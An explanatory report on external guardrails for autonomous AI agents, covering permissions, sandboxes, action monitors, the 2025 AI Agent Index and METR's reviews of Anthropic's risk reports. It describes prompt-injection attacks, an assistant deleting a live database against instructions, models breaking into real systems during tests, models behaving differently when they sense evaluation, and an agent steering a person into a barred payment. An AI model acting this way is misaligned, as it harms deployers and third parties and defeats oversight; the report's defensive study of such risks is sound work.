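# External guardrails for autonomous AI agents and how reliable they are

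## What is an AI agent, and what is an external guardrail?

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it choose and carry out a series of actions towards a goal. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text for the reader to act on, an agent can send the email, change the file, run the program or make the payment, often taking dozens of steps with nobody watching each one. An external guardrail, such as a spending limit at the bank, is a control on an agent that works from outside the model and does not depend on the model behaving well.

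Several parties are involved with any AI agent. The developer trains the model; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the best-known developers. The agent builder, sometimes also the developer, connects a model to tools and sells or publishes the result. The deployer puts the agent to work and gives it access to systems. Third parties have no agreement with any of these but may still be affected by the agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 prominent general-purpose agents on the market at the end of 2025. Twelve were chat applications with tools attached, five operated a web browser or a whole device, and thirteen automated office work. Almost all ran on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

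Suppose the owner of a furniture maker with a dozen employees buys an agent from a bookkeeping-software company, which built it on a model rented from a developer. The agent reads suppliers' emails and pays their invoices, so the owner has connected it to the company mailbox, the supplier records and the bank account. The owner is the deployer, and the bookkeeping-software company is the agent builder. A customer whose home address appears in a supplier's email is a third party, and has probably never heard of the agent.

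### The agent loop

The model in this arrangement never pays anybody. It produces text, and other software acts on the text. In Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for builders who use the company's Claude models, the rule is that "the model never runs anything on its own". The work goes round in a loop:

1. The surrounding software, which engineers call the harness, sends the model its standing instructions, a list of the available tools, and the occasion for the work: here, a new email from a timber supplier.
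2. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a structured request naming a tool and its inputs, such as "open the attachment to message 212".
3. The harness runs the tool, using a credential that the other system accepts, such as a mailbox password or a key to the bank's payment service.
4. The harness adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole of it back to the model.
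5. The model returns its next tool call, and the cycle continues until a reply contains none.

Paying one invoice might take an agent five rounds: open the attachment, look up the supplier, find the matching order, make the payment, and write back to the supplier. Longer jobs take many more. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the same cycle in OpenAI's coding agent and mentions that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before returning to the user.

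An agent affects the world only when some piece of software runs a tool, and software placed at that point can refuse to run it. Who controls that point depends on the tool. According to Anthropic, most tools run on the builder's or the customer's own machines, but the model developer runs web search and some code execution on its own servers, and the builder normally sees those requests only after the result has come back. A sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to limit what an agent's actions can reach, may also cover only some tools. Bolin points out that Codex's sandbox covers only the built-in tool for running commands, and that tools a user connects from elsewhere have to enforce their own limits. A buyer told that an agent "runs in a sandbox" therefore still needs to know which tools the sandbox covers.

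The loop also puts the owner's instructions, the supplier's email and the contents of the PDF into one conversation as text. This makes prompt injection possible, in which an agent treats text placed in material it reads as an instruction.

An agent's credentials deserve as much attention as its model. In *Back to the Future*, two identity specialists at NIST, the US standards agency, describe seeing people give agents their own logins, or long-lived keys that work for anyone who gets hold of them. If the furniture maker's owner gives the invoice agent the bookkeeper's bank login, the agent can pay anyone the bookkeeper can pay, and the bank's records will show the bookkeeper making the payments. The agent's permission (what its accounts and credentials technically allow) is then broader than its authority (what the owner meant it to do), which is to pay genuine invoices for goods that arrived.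 Nobody has written that limit down in a form the bank could enforce.

### Five levels of autonomy

Engineers graded automation long before language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting agents by risk, traces the habit to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for controlling undersea equipment from a distance, and to the later levels for self-driving cars. For agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, drew up a five-level scale based on the role that remains for the user. Applied to the furniture maker, with the bookkeeper as user, it runs as follows:

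1. **Operator.** The bookkeeper works through the invoices and calls on the agent for help, for instance to pull the total out of a long PDF.
2. **Collaborator.** The two divide the pile between them. The bookkeeper can edit the agent's work or take it over at any point.
3. **Consultant.** The agent plans and carries out the payment run and comes to the bookkeeper for advice, such as which supplier can wait until Friday. The bookkeeper can ask for changes but may not be able to take the controls.
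4. **Approver.** The agent pays by itself and comes back only when something blocks it or when a payment is of a kind that needs a signature.
5. **Observer.** The agent pays everything. The bookkeeper can read the log and press an emergency off-switch.

Feng and colleagues treat the level of autonomy as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is, so even a very capable agent may have to ask before every step. They also separate autonomy from agency, which is roughly how much the agent's tools allow it to do. An agent that runs calculations all day without supervision has a lot of autonomy and very little agency. Both matter for judging danger, because an unsupervised agent that can only read invoices is less worrying than a lightly supervised one with access to a bank account.

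Their proposed way of measuring the level doesn't fit well with this, because it comes close to measuring capability again. An evaluator would run the agent alone, then add approvals, then consultation, until the agent passed a set success rate. The help it had needed would determine its level. They also concede that there can be little difference between an approver and an observer, since an agent that needs one simple approval to do something risky is about as risky as one that needs none.

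Among products on the market, Staufer and colleagues placed ordinary chat assistants between operator and consultant, and browser agents at approver or observer. A person setting up an office agent directs nearly everything. Once the agent is running, it often works anywhere from consultant to observer, and an event such as an incoming email can start it unprompted. The invoice agent is an office agent that is already running.

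### Outside the model, and outside the company

Developers build controls into the model itself by training it to refuse harmful requests and to stop when instructions are unclear. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) reports that Claude checks in with the user about twice as often on complex tasks as on simple ones, and credits training that rewarded pausing over guessing. Such training is useful, but Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that measures in the model "shape only what the agent tends to do", while limits in the environment set what it can reach. For example, a well-trained invoice agent will usually decline to pay a suspicious account. If its credential can pay only accounts on an approved list, a payment to any other account fails whatever text the model produces.

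Written instructions, such as "Never pay new bank details without asking", belong with the controls inside the model because they work only if the model follows them. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the case of a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. A second model that reviews the agent's tool calls is harder to classify. Anthropic groups such reviewers with the model-level defences because they also make mistakes. However often they err, they still count as external guardrails because they can block a call without the cooperation of the agent's own model.

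*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), from the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues for shared systems and protocols external to agents, comparable to the HTTPS protocol that websites rely on. These systems, which no single builder could supply alone, would tie an action to a particular agent or person, shape how agents interact with one another, and detect and remedy harm.

"External" can also mean outside the company that profits from the agent. The bookkeeping-software company may sell the furniture maker an excellent check on payments that runs outside the model, but it also decides how strict the check is, tests it, and chooses which results to publish. It has customers who dislike interruptions and competitors who charge less. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper OpenAI published in December 2023, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues warned that builders in competitive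 markets might cut back on monitoring to offer lower prices. Anthropic, which has its own stake in the matter, writes that each developer uses its own methods to test for prompt injection and that "none are independently verified".

Independence from the model and independence from the seller can each exist without the other. A daily limit set by the bank has both, while the seller's own payment check is independent only of the model. A laboratory that measures how often a model refuses fraudulent requests, solely for the public's benefit, is independent of the seller, but it is measuring a control inside the model. The deployer is not quite disinterested either. The furniture maker wants its invoices paid at low cost and has more reason to protect its own bank balance than its customers' addresses.

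### The possible guardrails

The table sorts the possible controls by the moment at which they act, with the invoice agent as the case.

| Moment | Guardrail | What it would mean for the invoice agent | Who could impose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Testing | Someone tries the agent on ordinary, garbled and fraudulent invoices before it touches real money | Developer, agent builder or deployer; an independent tester with access; the state, by requiring it |
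| Before release | Approval | An outside body has to agree before the agent goes on sale, or caps its level of autonomy | The state; a certifier whose verdict buyers or insurers insist on |
| At each action | Permissions | The agent's bank credential pays only listed suppliers, up to a daily limit | Deployer; agent builder, through default settings; the bank |
| At each action | Sandbox | Attachments open on an isolated machine that cannot reach the payroll files | Agent builder or deployer; developer, for tools on its own servers |
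| At each action | Action check | Software compares each proposed payment with the order, then allows it, blocks it or refers it to a person | Agent builder or deployer; developer, in its own products; the bank |
| At each action | Human approval | The bookkeeper confirms large payments and changed bank details | Agent builder or deployer; the bank; the state, for some kinds of decision |
| In the surroundings | Identification | Emails and payments carry a marker showing that an agent made them, and for whom | Developer or agent builder; third parties, by turning away unmarked agents; the state |
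| In the surroundings | Logs | A record that the agent cannot alter keeps every tool call and result | Developer, agent builder or deployer; the state, by requiring it |
| In the surroundings | A way to stop the agent | Someone cancels the credential, halts the program or cuts off the model | Deployer, agent builder or developer; the data centre or the bank; the state, by order |
| Afterwards | Incident reports | The firm or the builder tells others how a wrong payment happened | Any party, voluntarily; the state, by requiring it |
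| Afterwards | Liability | Whoever could have prevented the loss pays for it | The state, through courts and statutes; the parties, by contract |

The deployer appears in most of the middle rows, but a furniture maker with a dozen employees has no security department to operate those controls, so in practice it will use the builder's default settings. The state usually requires others to operate controls rather than operating them itself. A developer can cut off a customer only while it runs the model on its own machines, so it cannot stop someone from using an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.

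For the approval row, Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body, such as a government institute, a non-profit or a company, test an agent and issue an "autonomy certificate" stating the highest level at which it may run. The certificate would cover one set of tools in one setting, so the bookkeeping-software company would have to apply again if it added a tool for opening new supplier accounts.

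Much of the table was already in the OpenAI paper of 2023. Shavit and colleagues listed seven practices:

- checking that the agent suits the task;
- restricting its actions and requiring approval for some;
- giving it cautious default behaviour;
- making its activity legible to the user;
- monitoring it automatically;
- making its actions traceable to a person;
- keeping the ability to shut it down.

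They use different terms, calling the agent builder the "system deployer" and the deployer the "user". They also say plainly that the seven are not enough, and that none deals with attackers hijacking an agent. The table omits cautious defaults because those work mostly inside the model.

In the paper's best-known example, a user asks an assistant to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund. The developer could have trained a better model, the builder could have required approval before any purchase, the user could have withheld the power to buy, and the airline could have asked for a human's consent. Shavit and colleagues conclude that each of them can blame the others, and that the blame may fall on someone who could not reasonably have prevented the loss. They want at least one person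 or organisation to be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a survey by Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), assigns controls to the stages of an agent's work: filters on inputs, checks of the plan against the agent's constraints, permission gates and sandboxes for actions, tests for anomalies afterwards, and tamper-evident logs throughout. This arrangement suits an engineer building one agent. All of these controls operate while the agent is running, so they leave open who decided to run it and who is liable when it goes wrong.

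Few of these guardrails are new. Banks had payment limits and computers had access logs decades before anyone connected a language model to either. NIST's specialists regard the weaknesses they list as long-standing problems in identity management, to be fixed mostly by applying known standards properly: a separate identity for each agent, short-lived credentials and narrow access. This is a serious position, and much of the table supports it. But agents are less predictable than the ordinary programs that use credentials, because an agent's next call depends on whatever text has reached the model so far, not just on what a programmer wrote. NIST's specialists also warn that agents can try unexpected routes to a goal and find forgotten credentials along the way.

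### What "reliable" means

A guardrail is reliable if it works in real use with a known failure rate, even when people try to defeat it or the model does not cooperate.

The insistence on a known rate comes from older branches of engineering. Rabanser and colleagues surveyed aviation, nuclear power, cars and process control, and found that all of them look for consistent behaviour, graceful handling of disturbances, foreseeable failures and a bound on the harm when failure comes. They also set numbers: the US aviation regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. For agents, the same researchers score safety as

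safety = 1 − P(violation) × E(severity, given a violation)

where a violation is a breach of a set constraint, and its severity counts as 0.25, 0.5 or 1. They keep this score out of their overall reliability average, because averages bury rare disasters. The score can bury them as well. An invoice agent that commits a minor breach in 4 per cent of its tasks gets 0.99, and so does one that empties the account in 1 per cent of them. A failure rate is of little use until one knows what kind of failure it counts.

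Conditions of real use matter because a test covers only the tasks its designers thought to include. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns that rankings of agents shift with the sample of tasks, their difficulty and the choice of judge. It adds recoverability and governability to the qualities that evaluators should measure in systems that act on the outside world. For the furniture maker, recoverability depends on whether the bank can get the money back.

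Rabanser and colleagues study agents that go wrong by themselves and leave out deliberate attacks. Anyone who can write to the furniture maker can attack its agent, so we also need to know how often attacks get past a guardrail. That rate depends heavily on whether it is counted per attempt or per attacker. Anthropic reports that on one test of prompt injection, attacks on its Claude Opus 4.7 model succeeded about 0.1 per cent of the time on a single attempt and 5 to 6 per cent of the time when the attacker could make 100 attempts and adapt. Repetition alone could explain the increase, since 100 independent attempts at 0.1 per cent each would succeed at least once about 9.5 per cent of the time. Emails cost nothing to send, so the rate per attacker is the one to plan around.

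The hardest requirement for an external guardrail is that it work without the model's cooperation. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a design that does this to prevent password leaks. The passwords for outside services sit in a vault, and a separate program fetches them and makes the call, so neither the model nor the harness ever holds them. A hijacked agent therefore cannot leak the passwords, but it can still request calls that they allow. Narrower permissions would reduce that risk but not remove it. Shavit and colleagues observed in 2023 that an agent barred from an action might use an action it is allowed, such as sending an email, to get a person to do it instead. For example, an invoice agent that cannot pay new accounts could tell the bookkeeper that a supplier's bank details have changed and the bill is overdue, and the bookkeeper might well pay it.

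## What guardrails do agents on the market have, and who has tested them?

Buyers usually have to rely on what sellers publish to learn which guardrails a product has, and most sellers publish little. The fullest survey is the 2025 AI Agent Index, for which Staufer and colleagues collected public information on 30 agents as of 31 December 2025. They read documentation, websites, papers and company policies, opened accounts where they could, and wrote to the companies. They ran no tests, so the Index documents what companies disclose. It is also nearly a year old and does not cover later versions.

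### How the Index works

Searches using language models found 95 candidate agents. To qualify, an agent had to make at least three tool calls without help, be able to change things on a computer, work towards loosely specified goals, and reach at least the "collaborator" level of autonomy. It also had to be prominent, which meant meeting any of three criteria: heavy search traffic, a developer worth at least $1 billion, or a developer that had signed certain safety pledges. Finally, the public had to be able to use it for general work without engineering skills.

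The last condition rules out specialised agents, so the Index could not have included the furniture maker's invoice agent, however popular it became. The Index covers the large, well-funded end of the market. Smaller builders may well document less, but Staufer and colleagues say only that smaller agents may show different patterns.

Seven of the researchers filled in 45 fields for each of the 30 agents, a total of 1,350 entries. The fields cover the product, the company behind it, and the agent's technical abilities, autonomy and controls, interactions with outside systems, and safety. Each researcher handled the same fields for every agent, and a second person checked every entry. Companies then had four weeks to correct the results. About a quarter replied, but only four gave substantive replies.

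### What the researchers found

Eight of the Index's 45 fields concern safety, evaluation and social impact. The Index found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries in these fields across 30 agents (56 per cent), compared with 17 per cent of entries across all 45 fields. Agents for office work lacked public information for 66 per cent of their safety entries, browser agents for 60 per cent and chat assistants for 44 per cent. Only Anthropic's Claude Code had public information in all eight fields, while the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI each had it in one.

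| What the public record showed | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A sandbox or similar isolation | 9 |
| Built-in limits on what tools may do | 8 |
| Defences against prompt injection | 7 |
| No guardrails of any kind | 9 |
| A way for the user to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
| Autonomous operation with no stop control on record | 4 |
| No default practice of telling people that they are dealing with an AI | 21 |
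| No results from the company's own safety tests | 25 |
| No information about third-party testing | 23 |
| A system card for the agent itself | 4 |
| A bug bounty or another channel for reporting security flaws | 18 |

User approval before an action is less consistent than the autonomy levels might suggest. Three command-line coding agents ask before they edit a file or run a command. Four browser agents ask only before riskier steps, such as logging in or paying. Five products have a "watch mode", in which the user follows critical actions live. With Perplexity's Comet and Browser Use's agent, users cannot easily intervene after sending a request until the agent finishes.

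The four autonomous agents with no documented stop control were Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx and n8n's agent builder. On some business platforms, the stop control halts every agent at once, so a company that wanted to stop one suspicious payment would also have to shut down the agent that answers its customers. Ten products show a detailed trace of the agent's actions and reasoning, while twelve have no usage monitoring or only warn users who reach their usage limit.

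Few agents are easy for outsiders to recognise. Seven have published, stable technical details that a website can check, six identify themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser, and only ChatGPT Agent signs its web requests cryptographically.

Published tests are the scarcest item. Several developers publish a system card for each model, which describes the system, the tests they ran and the safeguards they added. But the researchers found cards for the agent as a whole only for ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (One passage of their paper counts only two.) According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page, 13 of the 30 agents operated at the highest levels of autonomy, and only those four of the 13 had any published safety evaluation of the agent. Third-party testing was on record only for Claude, ChatGPT and Codex.

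Nine agents have published capability scores, often without safety results. Staufer and colleagues call this a weaker form of "safety-washing", in which a company publishes broad safety principles but is selective with the evidence. Commercial incentives could explain the pattern even if companies don't intend to mislead, since high capability scores help sell a product and a table of successful attacks does not.

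### What "none found" means

The researchers wrote "None found" where they could find no public information and "None" where they could confirm that something was absent. The nine agents without documented guardrails may therefore have some. A bookkeeping-software company, for example, might check every payment but not disclose this, perhaps to avoid explaining the check to fraudsters. The researchers also relied on documents in English and Mandarin, so they may have missed information in other languages. Only one of the five agents from companies incorporated in China had a published safety framework, but the researchers note that the others may have unpublished ones.

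Still, a company with a good sandbox had four weeks to point it out and could have gained some free publicity by doing so. A company's silence is therefore some evidence that it did not have one, but the evidence is weak because an email from academics can easily fail to reach anyone able to answer it.

A documented guardrail does not necessarily work. Companies say that nine of the agents they sell have a sandbox, but the Index did not include any attempts to break out of one. Without a failure rate, a buyer cannot tell a strong sandbox from a weak one. The Index therefore cannot establish how many agents are safe, though it does show that a careful buyer could check very few of them from public documents. A buyer who cannot find out whether a guardrail exists should plan as if it does not.

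### Why testing the model does not test the agent

Tests of the underlying model mostly cannot replace the missing agent-specific cards, because other companies add the tools, credentials and settings after the model's developer has finished testing.

Suppose the developer tests whether its model refuses to help with invoice fraud, without connecting it to a bank, and the model does well. The bookkeeping-software company then adds a payment tool and tries the agent on a dummy account, with approval required for every payment. The furniture maker's owner connects the bookkeeper's real bank login and, tired of interruptions, switches approval off for bills under $2,000. Both companies can truthfully say they tested their part, but nobody has tested the agent with a real bank account and no approval for smaller bills, because that setup didn't exist until the owner created it. The model is the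 same, but a mistake that would only have produced bad text in the developer's test can now send $1,999 to a stranger without anyone approving it.

Staufer and colleagues say that safety-critical behaviour comes from an agent's planning, tools, memory and policies as well as its model, and warn that documents about the model alone may falsely reassure regulators and buyers. Their three case studies show how differently companies divide the work.

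| | ChatGPT Agent | Perplexity Comet | HubSpot Breeze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of product | Chat assistant that can act on websites | Web browser with a built-in agent | Platform on which businesses set up their own agents |
| Who controls what | OpenAI makes the model and the surrounding software, and can see how people use them | Perplexity has direct access to the browser in which the agent works | HubSpot runs the platform, OpenAI supplies the model, the customer configures the agent |
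| Autonomy | Collaborator to approver | Approver to observer | Operator to consultant during set-up, observer once events trigger it |
| Approval | Before sensitive steps such as checkout | None once a task has begun | On by default, but agents that start automatically can run without it |
| Containment | A hosted virtual computer with limited network access for its command line | None found beyond measures against prompt injection | The agent works mainly on the customer's own databases and tools |
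| Published safety evidence | A system card for the agent | None found | Compliance certificates, and a penetration test without method or results |

OpenAI is in the best position of the three to test a whole agent, because it makes nearly all of it. Its system card for ChatGPT Agent reports tests of forbidden uses, attempts to talk the model out of its rules, and hacking ability, among other things. Most chat agents run on another company's model, so their builders cannot coordinate safety from the model upwards in the same way. Even when one company controls every layer, safety still depends partly on the user, because the same chat window answers questions and makes purchases, and a user may not foresee which requests will lead to action in the real world.

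Comet had the highest autonomy in the Index, but Perplexity disclosed very little about it. Perplexity had published research on reducing prompt injection, but the Index found no safety results for Comet itself. Security researchers found several ways to attack it during 2025. Some used prompt injection from malicious web pages, and others used a specially built link to extract data from services the user had connected. These findings are the closest thing on the public record to an outside test of Comet.

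Breeze is the closest of the three to the furniture maker's situation. HubSpot cannot foresee every way customers will use its platform, and customers cannot inspect the model underneath. Whether a Breeze agent asks before acting depends partly on a setting the customer chooses, so two customers with the same product can have very different guardrails. The certificates are of limited help here. They show that a company meets a standard for matters such as data security or privacy, but a company could hold all of them and still have an agent that pays forged invoices.

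This split leaves each party a reasonable job. A developer can measure how often attacks on its model succeed and publish the rate. An agent builder can test the tools and default settings together and warn customers which settings weaken protection. Only the deployer knows which credentials the agent holds. Testing the model alone still has some value because the 30 agents share so few underlying models. A small number of evaluators can examine those models closely, and a weakness in one will matter to many products.

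### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The closest outside scrutiny in 2026 has been of a developer, Anthropic. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of the documents in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers, among other things, misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims that its developer did not intend. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, notes that the company raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". The commentary also points to an admission that one external guardrail, a classifier meant to prevent chemical and biological misuse, had a gap for eleven months before Anthropic noticed, even though the company had every reason to want it working.

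Anthropic argues that its models probably lack strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment is unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe anyway. These safeguards include sandboxes, human or automated review of code changes, classifiers that block actions, and monitoring that checks records afterwards. With these safeguards, Anthropic considers catastrophic harm "likely to be mitigated" if the misalignment is known or appears only in some contexts, but only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated if it is unknown and pervasive.

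In October, three METR researchers examined this case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the risk report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither. After the company commented, METR made only minor changes and did not alter its conclusions.

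The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low as of July 2026. They attributed this mostly to the limits of the models' abilities, and little to safeguards or to training the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. The internal version included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, and these led the reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

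This agreement is less reassuring if the risk is low mainly because the models cannot yet do catastrophic damage, since the risk will then rise as they improve unless the safeguards improve too. The review also has limited relevance to agents in ordinary use, because Anthropic's argument concerns catastrophes, which it considers less likely to come from customers' use than from use inside the company. A bad payment could lose a firm its savings without being a catastrophe in this sense. But the reviewers saw a well-documented company's monitoring more closely than the public can, and it looked worse up close. That is a reason for some caution about guardrails that other companies describe but nobody outside has examined.

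METR had once before accepted a conclusion while rejecting much of the case for it. In May, METR (2026) agreed that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. It based this partly on its own tests of the model, and said it would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone. That evidence included a staff survey with a small sample, in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". The miscount is a small error, but outside reviewers are useful for catching errors like this.

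A harder problem is that a model may notice it is being tested and behave differently. In March, METR (2026) made this its main disagreement with an earlier Anthropic report, and in August Anthropic listed as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than it believes. Ordinary agents have the same problem. An invoice agent tested with invented suppliers and a toy bank may behave perfectly partly because they look fake. A payment limit at the bank avoids this problem because it applies however the agent behaves.

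### What 2026 has added

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a trial outside assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. It examined the agents that the companies use internally and the risk that such agents might run outside the companies' control.

Companies have also disclosed more about failures. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' real systems. All four happened during tests of hacking ability that the same outside partner had built. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 test records. It missed the fourth, but records that led to it surfaced in August while staff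 were assembling material to share with METR. A later search of about 481 million records found no others as serious.

The episode supports outside testing, since preparing evidence for an outsider revealed a case that the company's own search had missed. But the faulty test environment came from an outside partner, and, as is standard in such tests, the models were running without the safeguards against hacking that released versions have. Tests of dangerous abilities need their own guardrails because they also involve using an agent.

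The terms of access changed in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's, and named the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as further evaluators. It also mentions a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that the team had six members, who used desks and equipment that Anthropic supplied, and that the company kept the power to require some redactions.

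In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared without most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because Anthropic had redacted it. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose that redactions had affected the evidence behind them. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold by then.

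The October reviewers saw one document and could publish everything they wrote, while the November team saw far more but could publish less of the evidence that convinced them. In September, Cotra (2026) had argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* for putting publication first. Cotra, who works on METR's investigations but was writing in a personal capacity, considers companies' safety claims too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. When an evaluator publishes only a verdict, readers also can't tell a rigorous investigation from a friendly one. Deeper access probably helps evaluators find more problems, such as the one the November team found with the threshold, but the public then has to trust METR's judgement more.

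Repeatable tests would reduce the need for that trust. Responding to the October announcement, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. A repeatable test of an agent would specify the tools, credentials and settings as well as the model, so that another tester could build the same agent and attack it again.

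Almost all of this new scrutiny falls on a few developers and the gravest risks. None of these arrangements covers a company that rents a model and sells a bookkeeping agent built on it, and legal duties to test or disclose are still uneven. The furniture maker could ask its supplier which attacks were tried on the whole agent, under what settings, and what share succeeded. If the supplier has no answer, the owner can at least limit the bank connection to a nearly empty account, send the agent a few forged invoices, and see whether it pays them.

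## Can permissions and isolation keep an agent within its task?

Permissions and isolation can firmly limit what an agent can reach, but they cannot make it use that access only for its task. For example, an invoice agent whose bank credential covers only approved suppliers can still pay one of them twice. This example is close to current practice. According to The Stack, Alphabet's finance chief told investors in early 2026 that the company was deploying agents to pay and reconcile invoices.

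### Least privilege

Security engineers start from the principle of least privilege, which gives a person or program only the access the job requires. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) traces its formal statement to Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). Organisations have mostly not applied it since. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one vendor's finding that accounts on the cloud systems it analysed used only 1 per cent of their permissions, and a study in which 99.8 per cent of 447,000 automated workflows on the code-hosting site GitHub had more access than they needed.

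To apply the principle, the furniture maker's owner would stop lending the agent the bookkeeper's login and ask the bank for a separate credential with limits of its own:

- **Recipients:** it pays only accounts on an approved list of suppliers.
- **Amounts:** it pays at most $2,000 at a time and $5,000 a day.
- **Actions:** it can make payments and check their status, but cannot add a supplier or raise a limit.
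- **Time:** it expires an hour after the payment run starts.

The daily limit is needed because an agent could get round a limit on single payments by making many small ones. It also lets the owner calculate the worst case. At $5,000 a day, an error that nobody notices for five working days can cost at most $25,000, and one that lasts a month can cost about $110,000. The expiry time prevents a thief who finds the credential in an old log file from using it.

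Even with these limits, the agent could pay an inflated bill from a genuine supplier, or a bill for timber that never arrived. To prevent that, the credential would have to specify the transaction, such as one payment of $1,240 to the timber supplier for order 381. OAuth 2.0, a widely used standard for giving one program access to another, normally grants broader permissions. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that a permission such as "read files" does not specify the purpose, the set of documents or when the task ends. A newer extension, Rich Authorization Requests, can carry the details of a particular transaction, but someone still has to turn "pay this week's bills" into those details.

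### Sandboxes, network limits and held actions

If the invoice agent opens attachments in a sandbox, a malicious PDF can damage only the isolated machine. The builder could also restrict that machine's network access to the mail server, the order system and the bank. The agent then couldn't upload the supplier records to an unknown website, but it could still email them to someone, because its job requires email.

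*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose et al., 2026) separates confinement from authorisation. Confinement means that nothing the agent does takes effect outside its environment without passing a monitor, and authorisation means deciding what the monitor should let through. The system runs the agent in a small virtual machine, with the monitor outside it. Tool calls and programs written by the agent both reach the monitor as file operations or network requests, so the agent cannot avoid the monitor by writing its own script. This guarantee assumes that the agent cannot break out of the virtual machine.

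The system also holds doubtful actions back while the agent carries on working. How it does this depends on the action:

1. Changes to files go into a separate copy, which the system later applies or discards.
2. An outgoing request can wait at the boundary if the agent does not need the answer yet. The agent gets a placeholder reply and continues.
3. A request whose answer the agent needs immediately cannot wait, so someone or something has to decide on it before it goes out.

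For the invoice agent, new entries could go into a copy of the accounts and payments could wait until the end of the run, but a request to look up an exchange rate would need an immediate decision. Waiting is useful because a single step often looks innocent. An update to a supplier's account number may just mean that the supplier has changed banks. If the agent then tries to pay that account three times the usual amount, the two steps together look much more suspicious, and neither has taken effect yet.

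Holding an action works only before it leaves the system. The furniture maker cannot withdraw an email that a supplier has read, and a bank may be unable to recover a completed transfer. Holding a step also disrupts long tasks when later steps depend on it. Hempel and colleagues tested open-ended tasks under attack and found that those that had to continue past one held action kept 90 per cent of their usefulness, while those that had to continue past two or more kept 62 per cent.

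### Why existing permissions fit agents badly

Companies designed their permission systems for employees and fixed programs. Employees often have more access than any one task needs, but their judgement and the risk of losing their jobs discourage them from misusing it. A fixed program has no judgement or job to lose, but its programmer can list in advance what it will do. An agent has no job to lose either, and it chooses its steps as it goes, so nobody can list them all in advance.

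Parkinson and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a coding assistant connected to GitHub. With one common type of access token, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can change things, in every repository its user can open. It needs only two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository. Researchers have reported an attack that exploited this excess access, in which instructions planted in a public repository led an agent to publish its user's private work. A token restricted to reading that repository would have prevented the attack. However, the user's next request might be to repair a failing program, which requires permission to write, and the one after that might involve another repository. The user can either keep issuing new tokens or, more conveniently, issue one broad token.

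The invoice agent has a milder form of the same problem. It needs the whole supplier file to report what the firm spent last year, but only one entry to pay one bill. *SkillScope* (2026) points out that the same action can be legitimate in one task and excessive in another. A permission attached to the agent rather than the task will therefore sometimes be wrong. The permission system could require a stated purpose for each request, but Surapani and colleagues warn that this statement may come from the model that the system is supposed to control.

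Agents also don't reliably choose the least powerful tool that will do the job. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), cited by Parkinson and colleagues, used 544 scenarios to test 11 agents, and 6 of them picked an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30 per cent of the time. The paper also describes instructions and extra training that encourage agents to try weaker tools first. These measures may be worth having, but they don't remove the access that agents don't need.

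### The confused deputy

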